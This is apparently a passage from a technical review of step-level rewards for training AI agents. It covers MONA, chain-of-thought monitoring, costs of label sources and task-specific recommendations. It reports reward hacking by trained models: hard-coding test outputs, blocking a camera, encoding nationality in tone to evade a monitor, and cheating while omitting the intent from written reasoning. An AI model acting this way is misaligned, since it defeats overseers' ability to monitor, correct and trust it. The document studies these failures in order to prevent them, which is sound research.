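The safe edit has the higher total, even though only the risky one can succeed. If the risky edit works more than 12.5% of the time, it has the higher total, so the distortion affects only hard tasks. On these, a developer might welcome partial repairs as something to learn from. Setting the potential to zero at submission would restore the theorem's condition, but in SWE-MILE the resulting deduction would fall mainly on the submission and could discourage the agent from handing in finished work.

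So Cui and colleagues' claim holds for the breaking step, with or without the caps, though not because of the theorem. They argue for it from the formula and don't count how often agents break and repair code. But attempts got shorter after training with step rewards, which suggests that such loops weren't common.

### Rewarding a forecast instead of the result

Exploits that take several steps work because later rewards flow back to earlier steps. If the agent weakens a test at step 3 and passes it at step 5, ordinary reinforcement learning credits step 3 with part of the reward from step 5. *MONA*, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts this connection. For each step, the agent learns to maximise only

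$$r_t = r^{I}_t + r^{A}_t$$

where $r^{I}_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}_t$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. Nothing that happens later affects the credit for step $t$.

The agent can still learn to plan, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. An overseer would probably approve of reading B, because the edit to A may have affected it. Weakening a test would earn nothing unless the overseer thought it was a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this rule the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to impress the overseer at the current step.

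Experiments in three environments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In the test-writing environment, the MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate tests. This result held across ten training runs with each method.

In the second environment, a model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that passed the monitor but scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same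 finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality in an application changed many of its decisions. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The third environment is a grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects this, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box. Agents learned to block the camera when they optimised over many steps, but not when they optimised over a single step. When the researchers added noise to the forecasts, agents had to look further ahead to complete the task, but within a certain range of steps they still completed it without blocking the camera.

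The source of the forecast matters. In the loan environment, the researchers replaced the overseer's approval with the result when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The hidden signals came back because the frozen copy also responded to the tone of the summary. This rules out labels from continued runs, such as those in Math-Shepherd, even if training passes no rewards back to earlier steps. Hindsight labels fail for the same reason. Of the sources covered so far, an AI judge that sees nothing after the step fits MONA best, but it also has the most trouble telling whether the edit to A will break B.

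Under MONA, the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Their experiments barely measure this limitation, because the overseer could recognise the intended behaviour in all three environments. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit into one step, such as code that hard-codes the expected outputs. In January 2025 the researchers thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

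*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalysed the published data from the grid environment, where ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of attempts and MONA led to none. It then replaced the perfect forecasts with forecasts from trained classifiers, which a developer would have to use in practice. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. It had trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million. An agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of hacking isn't evidence that learned forecasts are safe.

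### Judging the written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before each tool call, and a judge that reads this reasoning rewards it as well as the action. Suppose the bug-repair agent writes that it will hard-code the expected outputs, then does so and passes the tests. The judge deducts 0.5 for the stated plan. If an honest repair succeeds 40% of the time, the average rewards are as follows.

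| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hard-codes the outputs and writes that it will | 0.5 |
| Repairs the bug honestly | 0.4 |
| Hard-codes the outputs without mentioning it | 1.0 |

The deduction was meant to stop the hard-coding, but the agent earns the most reward by still hard-coding and leaving out the sentence. OpenAI researchers found this pattern in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). When they penalised a coding agent for stating that it intended to cheat, a little training reduced the cheating, but with more training the agent often cheated without revealing it in its reasoning.

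Basing the reward on a model's reasoning loses information that is hard to get any other way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, may contain things that training discourages in the model's outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model that writes down its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that omits it. Once the reward depends on the reasoning, the absence of such intentions may mean only that the model has learned to leave them out.

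The loan experiment is weaker evidence on this point. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention nationality and signaled it through tone instead. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. So the reward for correct decisions was enough to produce hidden signals without pressure from the monitor.

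In September 2026, OpenAI recommended keeping the chain of thought away from automated graders during reinforcement learning, in its guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, this is meant to prevent models from evading monitors that read their reasoning. The rule is easy to break by mistake. An OpenAI report covered training runs in which graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought of recent models, and presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

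So accidentally scoring an agent's reasoning during training doesn't always do visible damage. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also found that reinforcement learning at the scale of current frontier models doesn't seem to make their reasoning much less informative. But that finding is about reinforcement learning in general, not training that scores the reasoning at every step, which would put far more pressure on it than an occasional accident.

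A step judge that follows the recommendation reads the tool calls, their results and any messages to the user, but not the reasoning between them. It can't score a turn that contains only a plan, and it may misread an action whose purpose the agent explained in its reasoning. But the agent gains nothing from wording its reasoning to please the judge. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert the developer, as long as its verdicts don't influence training. Discarding every run the monitor flags would influence training, because the remaining runs would include those in which the agent cheated without writing it down.

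## Choosing and combining sources of step labels

How an agent can exploit its reward depends on where the step labels come from, so a developer has to weigh possible exploits alongside coverage, accuracy and cost. The table compares the four sources. It leaves out goal relabelling, which turns whole failed runs into demonstrations without distinguishing between their steps.

| Source | What must exist beforehand | Steps that get a label | Typical error | Cost | What an agent could exploit |
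|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | A test suite for each task and a copy of the environment to run it in | Steps that change the test results | Penalises a good edit that leaves the work half finished | One test run per change | Weak or editable tests |
| Continued runs | A check of the final result and a way to restore earlier states | Every step | Noise that hides small effects | Several new runs per step | Flaws in the final check |
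| AI judge | Written instructions and some human labels to check it against | Every step | Approves bad steps too often | One model call per step or per run | Confident wording, fake test output, padding |
| Hindsight credit | Finished runs, including some successes | Steps in successful runs, and with some methods in failed ones | Rewards luck | One scoring pass per step, or a quick calculation over shared states | Flaws in the final check |

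Continued runs and hindsight credit both value a step by the final result, so they share a weakness. If an agent can pass the final check by hard-coding the expected outputs, both will give high labels to the steps that set up the hard-coding.

### The cost of labelling one update

Suppose one training update uses 256 runs of 50 steps each, for a total of 12,800 steps to label, and ten steps in every run change a file.

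| Source | Extra work | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after each file change | 2,560 test runs | During the run |
| AI judge, one step at a time | 12,800 model calls | During the run |
| AI judge, whole run at once | 256 model calls | After the run |
| Eight continuations per step | 102,400 partial runs | During the run, from saved states |
| Likelihood-based hindsight | 12,800 scoring passes | After the run |

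The units in the middle column differ in size. A continuation from an average point in the run takes another 25 steps, so the continuations add about 2.6 million agent steps, 200 times as many as the update contains. Each continuation also requires resetting the environment, which according to Zhang takes seconds to minutes. At ten seconds each, the resets alone would take 284 hours of machine time. With the same computing power, the developer could collect about 50,000 more runs. Continued runs are therefore better suited to building a dataset once, or to checking another source of labels, than to labelling every update.

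Running tests takes much less time. Cui and colleagues measured 7.3 seconds per test run for issue repair, so ten runs take 73 seconds per attempt, and nearly all of that overlaps with the agent's own work. They measured 309 seconds per run when the task is writing whole repositories, so ten runs take 51 minutes, or 13 minutes with four copies running in parallel.

For the judge, the amount of text matters more than the number of calls. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a judge that scores one step at a time reads about 650 million tokens per update, unless the system stores the processed history between calls. A judge that reads each run once reads about 26 million, but it also sees how the run ended and can only be told to ignore the outcome.

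Hindsight labeling needs as many passes as the step-by-step judge needs calls, but these passes took only 8.3% of training time in the experiments by Tan and colleagues. GraphHCA's calculation over shared states is faster still. The system can compute hindsight labels only after a run's outcome is known, but it can score finished runs while others are still going.

Running judges or continuations in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the computing power they need, and any that share processors with the agent slow it down. Zhang leaves open whether developers should use a fixed budget for many runs with crude credit or fewer runs with precise credit, but conjectures that precise credit becomes more worthwhile as tasks get longer.

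### Studies that compare sources directly

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of scores on nine agent tasks, including online shopping, household chores, text games and tool use. The first was a reward model trained on tree-search labels. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters explored three of the tasks, branching out from promising states, and each state's label was the average reward of the runs that continued from it. The second was an implicit reward model, which learned from the outcomes of 16 complete runs per task and whose probabilities supplied the step scores, much as in iStar. The third was an AI judge, an 8-billion-parameter model with no special training.

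Each method then picked one of five runs by the original Llama model. The table shows average scores, which for most tasks measure how much the agent completed. ToolQuery tests calls to information tools, and SciWorld simulates science experiments.

| Method | All nine tasks | ToolQuery | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, most likely tokens | 52.7 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| AI judge | 52.1 | 83.1 | 29.3 |
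| Implicit rewards | 54.7 | 81.2 | 35.4 |
| Tree-search labels | 61.5 | 82.1 | 50.1 |

Tree-search labels did best overall, and a reward model trained on only 4,000 labelled states still averaged 57.6. The judge did slightly worse than a single run, but its choices may still have been better than random ones. The five candidates had to differ from each other, so a typical one may have been worse than the single run, and the comparison has no score for a random choice among them. The ranking of label sources also depends on the task. With a Llama model trained on demonstrations, implicit rewards and tree-search labels tied on ALFWorld at 94.8%.

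The reward model, trained on labels from the 8-billion-parameter model's exploration, also raised the average of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 12.6 points. Labels that depend on a weak agent can therefore be good enough to train a reward model that chooses among a stronger agent's runs.

These results are from February 2025, and the judge's last-place ranking is probably out of date, since the best judges in *AgentProcessBench* were far more accurate than an untrained model of that size. Xia and colleagues also used the scores only to guide search, so the results don't show which source of labels would be best for training an agent.

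Some 2026 experiments compare sources in training. On SWE-bench Verified, agents trained with Cui and colleagues' test-based step rewards scored 4 to 5 points higher than agents trained with two methods that rely on shared states. On WebShop, agents trained with rules that a language model wrote for Zhang and colleagues scored only about 3 points higher than agents trained with one of those methods. The gap may be wider in software because states rarely recur there. Both studies used small models, with at most 9 billion parameters.

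Scores from separate papers aren't enough to complete the ranking. In Zhang's audit of 42 papers, 40 compared their method with a matched baseline that gives credit to whole runs, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, and only 10 repeated the training. Most papers therefore give some evidence of whether their method beats outcome rewards, but little of how it compares with another source of step labels.

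### What each combination repairs

The obvious way to combine tests and a judge is to label edits with tests and label searching, reading and planning with the judge. The two kinds of score need separate scales. Suppose that in the bug repair, the judge gives the search and the two readings 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while the two edits get 0.075 and 0.125 from the tests. If training compares all five steps, their average is 0.52 and both edits score below it, even though they are correct. Comparing edits only with edits and readings only with readings avoids this, but the agent then has to learn from the outcome when to stop reading and start editing.

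According to Zhang's survey, Wei and colleagues (2025) got better results by labeling verifiable turns with programmatic checks and the other turns with an AI judge than by using either method alone. The survey gives no figures for the gain.

Each checker should also have its own evidence. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) trains a model to write web page components, and combines code analysis with several AI judges. The judge of visual quality receives the user's request and a picture of the page but never the code, so misleading code comments can't influence it.

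**Process rewards behind a gate.** A developer can also let a judge's score count only when a stricter check succeeds. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did this for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes programs in a single turn. Their method, earlier known as Posterior-GRPO, uses the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{tests}}=1]\;R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

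where $R_{\text{format}}$ and $R_{\text{tests}}$ are 0 or 1, and $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the model's reasoning. The last term counts only if the program passes every test.

The scorer behind that last term is weak. It was trained on pairs in which a larger model had rewritten a piece of reasoning to make it better or worse, and on 219 hand-checked pairs it picked the better one only 62.6% of the time. The gated method still averaged 58.5% across several coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for GRPO. When the researchers instead added the score to every attempt's reward, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 updates while performance stalled.

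If both programs are correctly formatted, a failed one can't get a higher reward than a successful one under either rule. The rules differ in how they reward failures, especially when every attempt fails. Without the gate, training favours the failure with the most convincing reasoning, whereas the gate gives every attempt the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. SWE-RM's score did help when its developers added it to the rewards of both failed and successful runs, but that score predicts whether a repair is correct, which is closer to the real goal than the quality of the reasoning.

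The gate therefore protects against a poor scorer but discards the information in failed runs. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) has the same limitation. Its judge divides credit among an agent's search rounds only in successful runs, because it is hard to tell which round caused a failure.

Partial credit from the compiler and tests can make up some of the loss. A shorter experiment by Fan, Zhang and colleagues penalized programs least for failing tests, more for crashing and most for not compiling. Adding these penalties to the gated reward raised the average score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 25.3% to 27.1%, but the score on the hardest problems fell from 9.7% to 6.9%.

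This scheme needs two changes for agents. The judge should read tool calls and results instead of the written reasoning, for the reasons OpenAI gives. The gate should apply only to positive scores, because a step that breaks a rule should keep its penalty even if the run succeeds.

**Tests with a learned verifier.** In *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter agent attempted each issue in SWE-bench Verified 26 times. The researchers then chose one attempt per issue using tests, a learned verifier that reads the run, or both.

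| Choice | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4 |
| Learned verifier | 42.8 |
| Tests | 43.7 |
| Both | 51.0 |
| Best possible choice | 64.4 |

Combining generated tests with a verifier works because they make different errors. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct repairs from the incorrect ones, so many candidates tied. For a few issues, up to a tenth of the tests passed wrong repairs and failed right ones. The verifier's scores rarely tie, but its attention can focus on the agent's claims of success. This seems a smaller problem than Jain and colleagues suggest, since a verifier trained without the agent's written thoughts still reached 41.4%.

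Their rule keeps the runs with the highest verifier scores, removes those that break more existing tests than the others, and ranks the rest by the number of generated tests passed plus the verifier's score. Suppose three repairs pass 8, 8 and 9 generated tests, with verifier scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05. If the first step keeps two, it removes the third repair even though it passed one more test, which may itself have been wrong. The verifier scores then break the tie between the other two, and the first ranks higher by 8.9 to 8.3. Without the first step, the result was 49.8%, and with only the project's existing tests it was 47.4%.

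Jain and colleagues rank finished runs, but a similar rule could score individual steps. The main reward for each step would come from the change in test results, and an AI judge would distinguish between steps that change the results equally.

**A judge calibrated on continued runs.** Running continuations for every step takes too much compute, but a small sample can show whether a judge's labels are related to success. Suppose a developer picks 100 steps that the judge labelled +1 and 100 that it labelled −1, from as many runs as possible, and runs eight continuations from before and eight from after each step. That takes 3,200 continuations, about 3% of the number needed to label one update. The estimated change in success rate would have a standard error of up to 0.25 for a single step, but at most 0.025 for the average over 100 steps, plus any real variation between the steps.

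If the +1 steps raise the success probability by 0.08 on average and the −1 steps lower it by 0.06, the developer can use 0.08 and −0.06 as rewards in place of the judge's +1 and −1. If both averages are close to zero, the labels don't predict changes in the success probability, and training on them would mostly add noise. Searches, edits and messages need separate samples, because a judge may be reliable on one and not on another. The developer also has to repeat the check as the agent changes. The check can't show whether the judge's labels reflect harm that doesn't change the outcome, such as an email to the wrong customer.

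### Repairing code with a test suite

For code repair, the main source of step labels should be the change in test results after each edit. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, likewise recommends tests as the primary reward for resolving issues, with learned preferences or similarity to a known fix used only in support.

In a guide to choosing methods, Zhang describes SWE-bench tasks as non-verifiable and suggests hindsight methods, among others. But Cui and colleagues verified intermediate states by running the tests on them. Zhang also bases some suggestions on a method's design, without any test of the method on the task in question.

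If the tests are too slow to run after every edit, the developer can run them once at the end and add a gated judge score. If a task has no tests, a separate agent can write some, and the system should freeze them before the repair begins.

Before training, the developer should run each test suite several times on the faulty code and on a known fix, and drop tasks with wrong or unstable results. The developer should then score a few hundred recorded runs and check whether the successful ones earn clearly higher step rewards. The rules behind SWE-Shepherd would have failed this check because they scored resolved and unresolved tasks almost equally.

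### Customer service under a written policy

A check of the final database can supply the outcome reward here, but it misses most policy violations that leave the right records. Many policies contain rules that a program can check when the agent makes a call. If an airline allows refunds only within 24 hours of purchase, the program can compare the purchase time with the current time before the refund goes through. These checks should be the main source of step labels. A judge given the policy text can label the agent's messages, which may promise something the agent can't deliver or ask for information it already has.

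Some second-hand evidence supports using judges in this setting. Zhang's survey reports that TARL, a method that uses an AI judge to score each turn, raised the pass rate on τ-bench by more than 6% over other reinforcement learning methods. TARL also mixed mathematics problems into the training, so some of the gain may have come from those.

If the judge proves unreliable, one can train on the outcome and the programmatic checks alone, or add implicit rewards, which don't need conversations to repeat. Continued runs are a poor substitute for the judge, because even a simulated customer adds randomness to every continuation.

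The most useful check before training is to plant known violations in recorded conversations and count how many the judge catches. If it catches 60 out of 60, its true miss rate for violations of that kind is probably below 5%. The developer should also include correct refusals, because a judge that favours conversations with satisfied customers may penalise an agent for following the policy.

### Open web research without a reference answer

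This is the hardest of the three tasks because there is no reliable way to tell whether a run succeeded. Without that outcome, continued runs can't be counted as successes or failures, hindsight methods can't trace credit back to earlier steps, and the gate has no test result to use. Zhang calls credit assignment under such uncertain rewards largely unsolved.

The remaining option is a judge that compares claims with evidence. The system saves every page the agent opens, and the judge checks whether a passage on one of them supports each claim in the final report. Pages that support a claim get credit, as do the searches that found them. To stop the agent from padding its report with easy claims, the developer can fix a list of questions for each task in advance and give credit only once per question. Searches that correctly rule something out still get no credit under this rule, so a judge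 that sees only the run up to that point has to label them.

The fallback is to train the agent on research questions with known answers and, on open questions, to use the judge only to choose among finished reports. A flawed judge then does less damage, because the agent doesn't learn to exploit it.

Before training on a research judge's scores, the developer should take reports that the judge approved, replace a cited page in each with one on the same topic that doesn't support the claim, and have the judge evaluate the reports again. Judges of computer-use runs often ignored changes to the screenshots and relied on the agent's own account. If the research judge still approves the claims, it is grading the agent's prose, and training on its scores would teach the agent to write convincingly.
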